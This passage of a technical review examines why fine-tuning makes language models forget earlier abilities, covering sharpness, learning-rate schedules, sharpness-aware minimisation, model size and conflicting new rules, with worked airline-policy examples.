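With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the first term is 0.2σ. A feature of size 1 changes the noisy loss by −0.80, one of size 0.5 by −0.15, and one of size 0.1 by +0.01. Every feature smaller than 0.2 increases the noisy loss, and the network learns these features last during pretraining.

Fine-tuning works similarly, except that the change has a direction. Suppose pretraining gives a feature the value 1 and the new task requires 3. Unrestricted fine-tuning moves it to 3, which raises the old loss by (3 − 1)² = 4. Learning the feature in pretraining had lowered the old loss by only 1, so the network would have been better at the old task after fine-tuning if pretraining had stopped earlier.

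A prior-preservation regulariser reduces this damage by adding a term to the training loss that penalises departure from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ, the feature ends at (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Final value | Rise in old loss | Remaining loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

At a penalty strength of 2, the harm from fine-tuning is smaller than the benefit of the feature gained in pretraining, so the longer pretraining is worthwhile again, but the model does worse on the new task. Springer and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds in general for their network, where a stronger penalty delays the harm from overtraining but always leaves more of the new task unlearned.

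Under the theory, a feature that pretraining has not yet reached stays at zero during fine-tuning. In the example, a network that stopped pretraining early would therefore keep a loss of 9 on that part of the new task. It forgets less partly because it learns less, which weakens the case against long pretraining. A fair comparison of forgetting needs models that have learned the new task equally well.

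### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

The way developers set the learning rate may increase sharpness during pretraining. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where x is a single weight and h is the sharpness. The slope is hx, so a training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. Training therefore cannot settle where the sharpness is above 2/η. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 20 to 200. In experiments with simple gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb to about the limit and stay there. Language models use more complicated training methods, and no one has proved that they behave the same way.

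Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the finished model. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), lowering the rate also lets the model move into sharper regions of the loss landscape, where it forgets more during fine-tuning.

They estimated sharpness in checkpoints of five language models. Calculating it exactly takes too much computation for large models, so they added a little noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the noisy and original versions. On a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the exact value.

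Two of the five models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, had a learning rate that stayed constant for much of pretraining and fell at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it began to fall. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each on Anthropic-HH. The loss of general ability jumped for checkpoints taken once the rate began to fall, and so did the change in the model's internal activations, which had been steady across earlier checkpoints. On this evidence, a model can be pretrained on far more text without becoming much more fragile, as long as its learning rate doesn't fall.

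This seems to conflict with the results of Springer and colleagues. Their small models all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive when pretrained on more tokens, so the final rate alone cannot explain the increase. But their schedule lowered the rate gradually over the whole run, which means longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. The two findings may therefore be compatible.

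Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that matching timing does not prove a cause. They tried to test their explanation directly by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate declining to zero over the second half. Sharpness hardly differed between the two runs and even seemed to fall slightly, so the experiment did not produce the effect that their explanation predicts. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of training text disturbed it, and either is plausible.

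Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a causal link in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, with and without the final decline in learning rate. The models without the decline were sometimes worse before fine-tuning, but they were consistently better afterwards and had flatter minima. The same was true of models pretrained for unusually long. Because Yano and colleagues set the schedules themselves, the schedule must have caused the difference. However, they measured performance after fine-tuning, which depends on both how much a model learns and how much it forgets.

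Longer pretraining can also make the outcome of fine-tuning less predictable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compares fine-tuning runs with and without small disturbances. In language models, including OLMo, the disturbed and undisturbed runs ended further apart when pretraining had been longer. In small image models, they ended closer together. This instability is different from forgetting, but it is another reason to repeat fine-tuning runs, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

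How training moves to the new data also matters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), OLMo-1B checkpoints suffered less from overtraining when training shifted gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss. Mixing in a constant share of pretraining text also helped. A company that fine-tunes a long-pretrained model can therefore reduce its fragility.

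### Pretraining for flatter minima

If sharpness causes forgetting, pretraining models to be flatter should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested this in more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. The models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights and were pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data covered code, mathematics, general instructions and music.

Their main method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

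Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model at a wide range of learning rates and compared forgetting between versions that had learned the new task equally well. This made their comparison of SAM with ordinary pretraining fairer than those in many studies of forgetting. In their main example, they fine-tuned a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens, to write code. Fine-tuning raised its loss on the old text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after SAM, 80% less. SAM's benefit was smallest when fine-tuning on general instructions, possibly because they resemble the pretraining text more closely.

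The advantage of SAM grew with longer pretraining, because fragility increased much more in the ordinary models than in the SAM models. To check whether SAM only slows learning, leaving a model similar to an ordinary one from an earlier stage, Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning. The SAM models still forgot less. This result matters for the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues because it shows that equally strong models can differ in fragility, depending on how they were trained.

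Two changes that take less compute also helped: a higher maximum learning rate in pretraining and a shorter final decline in that rate. Of the declines tested, one lasting 20% of the run gave the best model before fine-tuning, while the shortest, lasting 5%, gave the least forgetting for the same amount of learning. Developers who choose settings by the quality of the pretrained model would therefore choose poorly for later fine-tuning.

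Watts and colleagues then applied SAM briefly to a larger model. They took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining and trained it on 50 billion more, with or without SAM. The two versions scored almost the same on ten general tests, averaging 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without. After fine-tuning, the SAM version had lost less on three of the four datasets.

| Later change to OLMo-2-1B | Reduction in lost ability with SAM |
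|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | No improvement |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 40% |

The music result is uncertain because one passage of the paper reports a benefit on all four datasets, while the conclusion reports none for music. The result for 4-bit storage, which saves memory by rounding the weights, depends mostly on one test. The average fell from 43.2 to 38.9 without SAM and to 40.6 with it, but about four-fifths of that 1.7-point difference comes from a test of school mathematics, where the ordinary model dropped from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2.

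Measurements of the 60-million-weight models support sharpness as the explanation. SAM and higher pretraining rates both lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took. The simple formula was only a rough guide to the damage. Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the rise in old loss, especially at high fine-tuning rates. Springer and colleagues used even smaller models and found that loss rose well above the formula's prediction when the change was large. Both teams found that the formula worked well for small changes.

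Sharpness-aware pretraining is a safeguard that mainly model builders can use. An airline that downloads a finished model cannot choose its pretraining schedule, and 50 billion tokens of extra training is far more than it would need to teach the model a policy document. It could still check how candidate models respond to weight changes before choosing one. The benefit of SAM also remained when Watts and colleagues added a penalty on weight changes during fine-tuning, so precautions taken by the builder and the user can be combined.

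### Does this explain Qwen3?

These experiments provide the first real support for the hypothesis. Among models of the same design and size, those pretrained longer often performed better at the start but lost more performance from the same change to their weights.

It is less clear that Qwen3 is in the range where this matters. The number of pretraining tokens per weight gives a rough comparison.

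| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight | Catastrophic overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2.5 trillion | About 2,500 | Begins around here |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3 trillion | About 430 | Not found |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18 trillion | About 560 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | About 1,100 | Not tested |

Qwen3 lies between the OLMo model that showed the effect and the one that did not. The ratio may also be a poor guide, because the learning rate schedule seems to matter at least as much as the number of tokens.

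Qwen3's failures do not closely match overtraining either. In OLMo-1B, general abilities fell by a few per cent across several tests. Qwen3's score for general instruction following barely changed, while its ability to use a new policy in the prompt almost disappeared. Specific damage to the model's ability to use the prompt would explain this better than weights that are generally sensitive to change. Rofin and colleagues also describe sharper models as learning new features faster as well as forgetting old ones faster, whereas Qwen3 generally learned the new rules more slowly than Qwen2.5.

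None of the studies fine-tuned a model on a rule document or tested whether it forgot how to follow a policy in the prompt. The studies started from models straight out of pretraining, whereas Qwen3 became a reasoning model through later stages of SFT and reinforcement learning, which may have made its weights more or less sensitive. Watts and colleagues list reinforcement learning and adapters such as LoRA among the cases they have not studied. The models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than Qwen3.

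Rofin and colleagues' noise test requires no training, so anyone who can run Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B could compare their sharpness. If Qwen3 were no sharper, this explanation would be much weaker. If it were much sharper, the next step would be to give checkpoints of a single model the same instruction training and then teach each of them the same artificial policy.

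## Comparisons of larger and smaller models

Developers often release an open model in several sizes, so researchers can also compare models that differ mainly in their number of weights. Size is only a rough stand-in for a strong prior, because a comparison by size measures two effects at once. A larger model usually scores higher before fine-tuning and so has more performance to lose, but its extra weights may also leave more room for new material.

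In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that larger pretrained networks resisted forgetting better, as did networks pretrained on more data. The finding on data conflicts with the later experiments on long pretraining, in which models forgot more after pretraining on more text.

Later papers disagree about whether Luo and colleagues (2023) found that larger language models forget more or less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists the study in a table of earlier work as showing that forgetting worsens with size, with a drop of about 10% on the knowledge test MMLU. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) interprets the numbers the same way. But *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari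 and Agrawal, 2025) cites the study as evidence that larger models forget less.

### Points lost and share lost

Part of the confusion comes from how forgetting is measured, because absolute and relative forgetting can rank the same models differently. If a model scores S before fine-tuning and T afterwards, its absolute forgetting is S − T points and its relative forgetting is (S − T)/S.

For example, in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained two Llama models on instruction following and then tested them on five other tasks, including general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. These are the average scores on those tasks with a high learning rate.

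| | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.69 | 59.48 |
| After training | 24.92 | 33.56 |
| Absolute forgetting | 20.77 | 25.92 |
| Relative forgetting | 45.5% | 43.6% |

The larger model started 13.79 points ahead of the smaller one. After fine-tuning, it had lost about five points more but a slightly smaller share of its score, and it was still almost nine points ahead. If two models lose the same share of their scores, the higher-scoring one loses more points but stays ahead.

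When the new task was MMLU, the larger model lost more than the smaller one, both in points (33 against 24) and as a percentage of its original score (59% against 55%), but it again scored higher after fine-tuning.

Joshi and colleagues found that lower learning rates could preserve much of the gain on a new task with far less forgetting. At these lower rates, the order reversed and the larger model forgot less. After instruction training, the larger model lost 1.60 points and the smaller one lost 3.88. After MMLU training, the larger model gained 0.55 points on the other tasks, while the smaller one lost 2.72. The comparison is not exact because the larger model had a lower learning rate than the smaller one in every pair of runs. Even so, results from the same two models can appear to support either side of the argument, depending on the training settings.

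### Larger models that forgot more

Riemer and colleagues report the clearest case of forgetting that grows with model size. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or composing a headline, using 1,000 examples per task. They measured forgetting as the drop in the average score on six general tests and averaged the results over seven runs.

| Weights | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
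|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19% |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 26% |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 31% |

Higher starting scores cannot fully explain this, because the share of the score lost also grew with model size. After training, the largest model scored below the 7-billion-parameter model and slightly below the smallest model's original score. It had learned the new tasks only a little better than the others, gaining 2.9 points on a 100-point measure of similarity to the reference answers, compared with 2.3 for the smallest model.

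The share lost can still be misleading because most of the six tests offer fixed answer options, so blind guessing earns some points. If guessing alone would give an average score of about 20 points, the four models lost 33%, 38%, 37% and 43% of their score above that level, from smallest to largest. Larger models still tended to lose more, but the trend is weaker after this adjustment.

The trend disappeared when Riemer and colleagues added a moderate penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. The losses were then 1.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 points, and the models still learned most of what they had learned without the penalty. Larger models therefore do not necessarily forget more.

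### Larger models that forgot as much or less

Shenfeld and colleagues link forgetting to how far training shifts a model's answers on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions, varying the learning rate, batch size and length of training. They kept only the runs that came close to the best combination of new and old scores, which allows forgetting to be compared at the same level of new learning. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes. No model reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of its old performance.

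Joshi and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 and chose the settings separately for each model size, giving equal weight to new and old scores. The table shows the gain on each new task and the average loss across nine kinds of older ability, both in points.

| New task | 7 billion: gain | 7 billion: loss | 14 billion: gain | 14 billion: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
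| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The larger model lost fewer points on all three tasks, but it also had less to learn. In tool use, it started at 61.9 and the smaller model at 41.2, and both finished between 69 and 70. Strong prior ability on a task can reduce forgetting because the model needs to change less to reach the same level. At high learning rates, the 14-billion-parameter model also forgot catastrophically. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a lack of capacity alone cannot explain forgetting.

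*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range of sizes. It trained seven models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material and measured the relative change in many abilities. Overall, it found no consistent link between these changes and model size. In most of the exceptions, smaller models did worse. They lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and small and medium models accounted for most of the losses in mathematics and in the completeness of answers.

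The model family often mattered more than size. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, answers became 39% less wordy in Gemma models and 36% in Llama models, but only 3% in Qwen models. The largest Qwen model uses only some of its 80 billion weights for each token, so its size is not directly comparable with that of the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights also forgot much less than the version with 0.5 billion when trained on some language pairs and tested on others. Forgetting became severe as the training data grew.

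### Forgetting measured on the pretraining text

Some researchers measure forgetting by how much worse a model becomes at predicting its pretraining text, rather than by benchmark scores. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) did this for five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned all the weights and stopped each run when the model best predicted unseen text from the new domain.

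In these experiments, smaller models forgot more. For a model with N weights and D tokens of new text, without any pretraining text mixed in, the formula they fitted is

rise in old loss = A·D^β / N^α + E

where A, α, β and E depend on the domain. For scientific papers, they are 1523, 0.74, 0.30 and 0.06, which gives roughly these increases in loss per token:

| New text | 41 million weights | 1.27 billion weights |
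|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tokens | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 30 million tokens | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The constant E does not shrink as models get larger. Bethune and colleagues think it arises because fine-tuning at a constant learning rate undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining.

Forgetting can also be measured as the share of pretraining improvement that a model loses. The smallest models lost up to 80% of their improvement, while larger models kept more of theirs. However, pretraining a large model takes so much computing time that losing a smaller share can waste more of it.

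All five models were pretrained on 100 tokens per weight, so the larger ones were also trained on more text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tried to separate size from the strength of the prior. They pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. When models of different sizes had the same English loss before fine-tuning, the larger ones forgot less. Among models with 6 million weights, those pretrained for longer forgot more.

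Marek and colleagues attribute both results to capacity. Earlier research estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A small model that has already used most of this space must overwrite something to learn Spanish, while a larger one still has room. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not measure how much information each model had stored. The larger models also needed less text to reach the same English loss, so they had both more weights and shorter pretraining. Most experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer.

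### Why the results differ

| Work | Weights | Training | Measure | Forgetting in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | LoRA | Six general tests | More |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | SFT with many settings | Six general tests | About the same |
| Joshi and colleagues (Qwen2.5) | 7 and 14 billion | SFT with settings chosen for each size | Nine kinds of ability | Less |
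| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | SFT and training on preferred answers | Relative change in many abilities | No consistent trend |
| Bethune and colleagues | 0.04 to 1.27 billion | Training of all weights on new text | Loss on pretraining text | Less |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly under 0.05 billion | Training to a fixed new loss | Loss on pretraining text | Less |

The learning rate may explain why the first three studies disagree. The model family cannot, because all three used Qwen2.5 models of similar sizes. Riemer and colleagues picked one rate in early runs with the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all four sizes. If that rate was too high for the 14-billion-parameter model, that model would have forgotten more than it needed to. In the two studies that tried several rates at each size, forgetting did not grow with size. However, Thede and colleagues also used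 the same settings for every model and did not find that larger models forgot more, so a shared rate does not always produce that trend.

Bethune and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they trained their two largest models at less than a third of the others' learning rate. This probably does not explain their result. The formula still predicted the larger models' loss on the pretraining text to within 1% on average when fitted to only the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate.

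LoRA is another possible cause. It may affect large and small models differently, but none of these researchers compared it with full fine-tuning across the same range of sizes. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank training among the cases that still need study.

The amount of data is a less likely explanation. Riemer and colleagues suggest that larger models may forget less only when the new dataset is large, as in continued pretraining. But their 1,000 examples had at most 512 tokens each, or about half a million in total, and Bethune and colleagues found an advantage for larger models with even less text.

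The choice of tests probably matters more. At their highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues saw the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lose about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a free-form answer, such as programming and mathematics, but only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. A model trained to write headlines might start giving very short answers and fail programming tasks it still has the knowledge to solve. The larger model would then lose more points only because it solved more of these tasks before fine-tuning. This kind of damage would hardly change the loss on pretraining text. Riemer and colleagues included programming and instruction following among their six tests but reported only the average, so it is unclear how much of the trend came from those two.

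### What this means for two models of equal size

None of these results directly tests the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues, because Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B have about the same number of weights. Adding weights usually left forgetting unchanged or reduced it, whereas longer pretraining at a fixed size increased it, so it matters how a model became strong. Qwen3 had longer pretraining than Qwen2.5, which makes the fixed-size experiments the closer match.

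Qwen3's failures are still unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights can store 64 billion bits. A policy document of 50,000 tokens, at a high estimate of 20 bits per token, contains 1 million bits, or about 1/64,000 of that capacity. Even if Qwen3 were full, it would have to overwrite very little to store the rules.

Results from Thede and colleagues also suggest that strong recent models are not generally fragile. After SFT on legal data, Qwen3 models lost 2.1% of their instruction-following score on average, compared with 2.9% for Gemma and 13.5% for Llama. All three families became only slightly worse at answering questions from a supplied text. By contrast, Qwen3-32B failed almost completely when Liu and colleagues put a different policy in its prompt. Their narrow training data may therefore have contributed more to this failure than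 the model's strength did.

Measuring forgetting as a percentage of the starting score would not fix the comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models. With the full training method, Qwen3 lost 85% to 91% of its score on the replacement policy. Qwen2.5 had only about one point to lose, but losing it would count as a 100% loss. Qwen3 would then look far more fragile in points but slightly less fragile in percentage terms. Because the two Llama models swapped ranks, a fair comparison also needs a separate search for each model's best learning rate.

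## Experiments on new rules that conflict with old knowledge

Liu and colleagues used artificial policies that could hardly conflict with anything a model had already learned, but real company rules often contradict common practice. Training on such a rule might weaken a model generally, or it might mainly damage its answers to questions closely related to the rule.

### Three accounts and one baggage rule

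In the earlier example of the silver member in economy, the model knows the common rule that a second bag costs $50, and an airline trains it to make that bag free for silver members only. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations for why a model starts to get familiar questions wrong after this kind of training.

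The first explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to guess, because it rewards the model for answering every training question, including those it lacks the knowledge to answer. If so, errors should appear whenever training includes unfamiliar facts, whatever their subject.

Under the capacity account, new facts displace old ones because space in the weights is limited. If so, errors should be spread widely and increase with the number of new facts.

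A model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing its answer about one thing also changes its answers about similar things. The overlap account therefore predicts that errors will cluster among those similar things.

| Question after training | Correct answer | Habit | Capacity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second bag, silver member, this airline | Free | No special risk | No special risk | May go back to $50 |
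| Second bag, regular member, this airline | $50 | No special risk | No special risk | High risk of "free" |
| Second bag, silver member, another airline | $50 | No special risk | No special risk | High risk of "free" |
| Fee for changing a flight | As before | No special risk | No special risk | Low risk |
| Allowance of an airline the model has never heard of | Unknown | High risk of an invented figure | No special risk | May apply the new rule |

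One baggage rule takes up almost no space, so the capacity account predicts hardly any errors until the airline adds a great many rules.

### Invented cities and random codes

Kaplan and colleagues first checked that the new facts cause the loss, rather than fine-tuning itself. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 questions it already answered reliably and 8,000 it could not answer. They then tested it on other facts it had known reliably. Its score peaked at 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, the score ended at about 96%.

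To separate the three accounts, the researchers invented many places and taught the model which country each one is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

Training on a million new facts about places with name-like labels lowered the model's accuracy on real places it had known by 39 percentage points. When the labels were random codes, accuracy fell by at most 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. Whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or codes made little difference.

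Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces with random ones. Before training, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled that of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
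|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Equally unfamiliar facts did very different amounts of damage, which is good evidence for overlap and hard to explain by the habit account. The capacity account fails because the new facts take up so little space. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the model can hold 3 billion bits. Even if it was already full, storing the facts would displace only about 0.3% of its contents.

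However, none of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew. For example, Bergadena can be in Greece while Milan stays in Italy. The experiment shows damage to neighbouring facts, like the regular member's allowance in the baggage example. It doesn't cover cases like the silver member's, where the old answer has to change.

### Why firmly held facts should survive

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. It stores each fact as a link between a key, which represents the subject, and an answer. Keys for similar subjects overlap. When training strengthens a new link, the effect on an old question is

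change in an answer's score = push from training × overlap between the two keys

A model loses an old fact when another answer scores higher than the correct one. As a made-up example, suppose the usual fee for a flight change is $50, and "$50" starts 3 units ahead of "free". If training raises the score for "free" by 4 units and leaves the score for "$50" unchanged, "free" ends up 1 unit ahead and the model gives the wrong fee.

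| Old question | Overlap with the new rule | Push towards "free" | Old answer's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bag, regular member, this airline | 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.2 (lost) |
| Second bag, silver member, another airline | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Fee for changing a flight | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The pushes from many new facts partly cancel out, so the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts. The mathematics relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that keys stay fixed during training, so Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which facts are disturbed more.

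A larger initial lead should protect a fact, and the results fit this prediction. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts it had always answered correctly and by about 21 points on facts it had answered less consistently. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the losses were 11 to 12 points on the first group of facts and 18 to 19 points on the second. Firmer knowledge was therefore safer within each of these models, whereas Liu and colleagues suggested that Qwen3's richer knowledge made it more fragile.

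A firm prior may still cause trouble on the question that the new rule changes. Fine-tuning has to overcome the same lead for silver members that protects "$50" for regular members. A stronger prior could therefore mean less forgetting but more interference from old habits. Liu and colleagues treat these two effects together in their hypothesis.

### Keeping the outputs close to an earlier version

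Kaplan and colleagues propose a form of self-distillation as a fix. They first train the model for one pass on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train the model on known and new facts together, penalizing the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the copy's. The model lost about 2 points on known facts instead of about 15, and it still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty.

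The penalty also reduced how far the internal representations of known places drifted during training on name-like places, from about 11% to about 5%, the same as in training on random codes. A penalty on changes to the weights left forgetting close to 10 points in this test, so smaller changes alone do not explain the benefit.

The fix may work less well for a rule that contradicts the model's knowledge. The frozen copy did not strongly favour any answer about Bergadena, but it would favour $50 for the silver member's second bag, so the penalty would pull the model back towards that answer.

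### Contradictions can do wider damage

Two studies of contradictory facts fit the overlap account less well. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 models learned 2,000 old facts and 1,000 new ones, then 1,000 that contradicted the new ones. Learning the contradictory facts badly damaged recall of the 2,000 old facts, even though these were unrelated to the contradictions. This happened in both a small and a large version of GPT-2, even when the experimenters changed only neurons that the models seemed to use little for the old facts.

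*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar spread in PaLM-8B, a Google model. Facts that conflicted with common knowledge lasted longer through later training than ordinary or scrambled versions, and they influenced the model's wrong answers to logically unrelated prompts. Facts that are unrelated in meaning may overlap inside a model, for instance because they share a sentence pattern. A company therefore cannot assume that only baggage questions are at risk.

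Models also have difficulty learning when a contradiction matters. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) trained small models on an artificial network of facts, then fine-tuned them to answer questions with a false premise, such as "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" A third of the questions had an irrelevant premise, such as one about New York, which the model should have ignored.

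Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the answer mentioned in the premise. They never did well on the questions with irrelevant premises, although these were as common in training as the other kinds. A control task that changed the answer format without contradicting any stored fact reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the failure. When Yamin and colleagues mixed the false-premise questions into pretraining instead, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds, so the models were able to learn the distinction.

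### How often the old answer comes back

*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model still gives an outdated fact after training on its replacement. When questions were worded as in training, edits succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. The table shows the results for rephrased questions, for Qwen3-4B trained with LoRA on three sets of facts. The last column is the remainder.

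| Set of facts | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 25.3% | 9.8% | 64.9% |
| ZsRE | 69.0% | 6.8% | 24.3% |
| MQuAKE | 47.5% | 3.6% | 49.0% |

The old fact resurfaced in a minority of cases, but most failures were other answers. On CounterFact, the old answer accounts for only about 13% of failures. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a similar result with altered facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For facts the model had not reliably known, it gave the altered answer 56% of the time after training, and neither the altered nor the correct answer 37% of the time. An airline that checks only for the old $50 fee could therefore miss most errors.

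Later training can also revive old facts that had seemed to be gone. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same adapter on CounterFact and then on MQuAKE, this happened in 11.5% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 17.1% in Qwen3-4B.

They explain this with the margin between the new and old answers, ln p(new) − ln p(old). Suppose the model gives the new answer, "free", a probability of 0.6 and the old answer, "$50", a probability of 0.3. The model favors the correct answer, but the margin is only 0.69, and a later update could easily reverse it. If the probability of "$50" were 0.003, the margin would be 5.3. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of the new answer but can leave the old answer's probability high.

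The paper's method, CoRSA, adds a loss that rewards a wider margin and also trains for low sharpness. It reduced the old answer's share to 1.3%, 2.2% and 0.03% on the three sets, and revivals to 3.7% in Llama and 7.7% in Qwen3. Even with CoRSA, Qwen3-4B gave the new answer to rephrased CounterFact questions only 40% of the time.

A model that seems to have forgotten a fact may still store it but fail to retrieve it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting this way, though its evidence is indirect and does not show that the facts can be recovered.

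### Setting the strength of a prior

Researchers usually have to estimate how strongly a model has learned something. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, controlled this by writing all the pretraining text. They trained small models, most with 10.7 million weights, on 9 million text games each. In one game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time with the usual lock. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does.

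If the lock changes in a share v of games, then after k failures of the key an ideal player should believe that it has changed with probability

v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k]

For v = 0.05, this gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice above about 44%. The models learned from a player who switched with exactly these probabilities, and the models' own probabilities closely matched the player's.

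Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often a rule appeared in pretraining, from 900 to 90,000 games. Models changed their responses less with each failure when the rule had appeared in only 900 games, although earlier work on learning from different kinds of data had suggested that they would resist changing familiar rules more. Resistance to change depended more on how reliable the rule had been. When the lock changed in 30% of games instead of 5%, the models gave the hammer a 67% probability after one failure instead of 22%.

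Reinforcement learning then made the models more decisive. For the rule that changed 5% of the time, the probability of switching after one failure fell from 22% to 10%; retrying the key was the better choice at that point. After two failures, the probability of switching rose from 56% to 77%.

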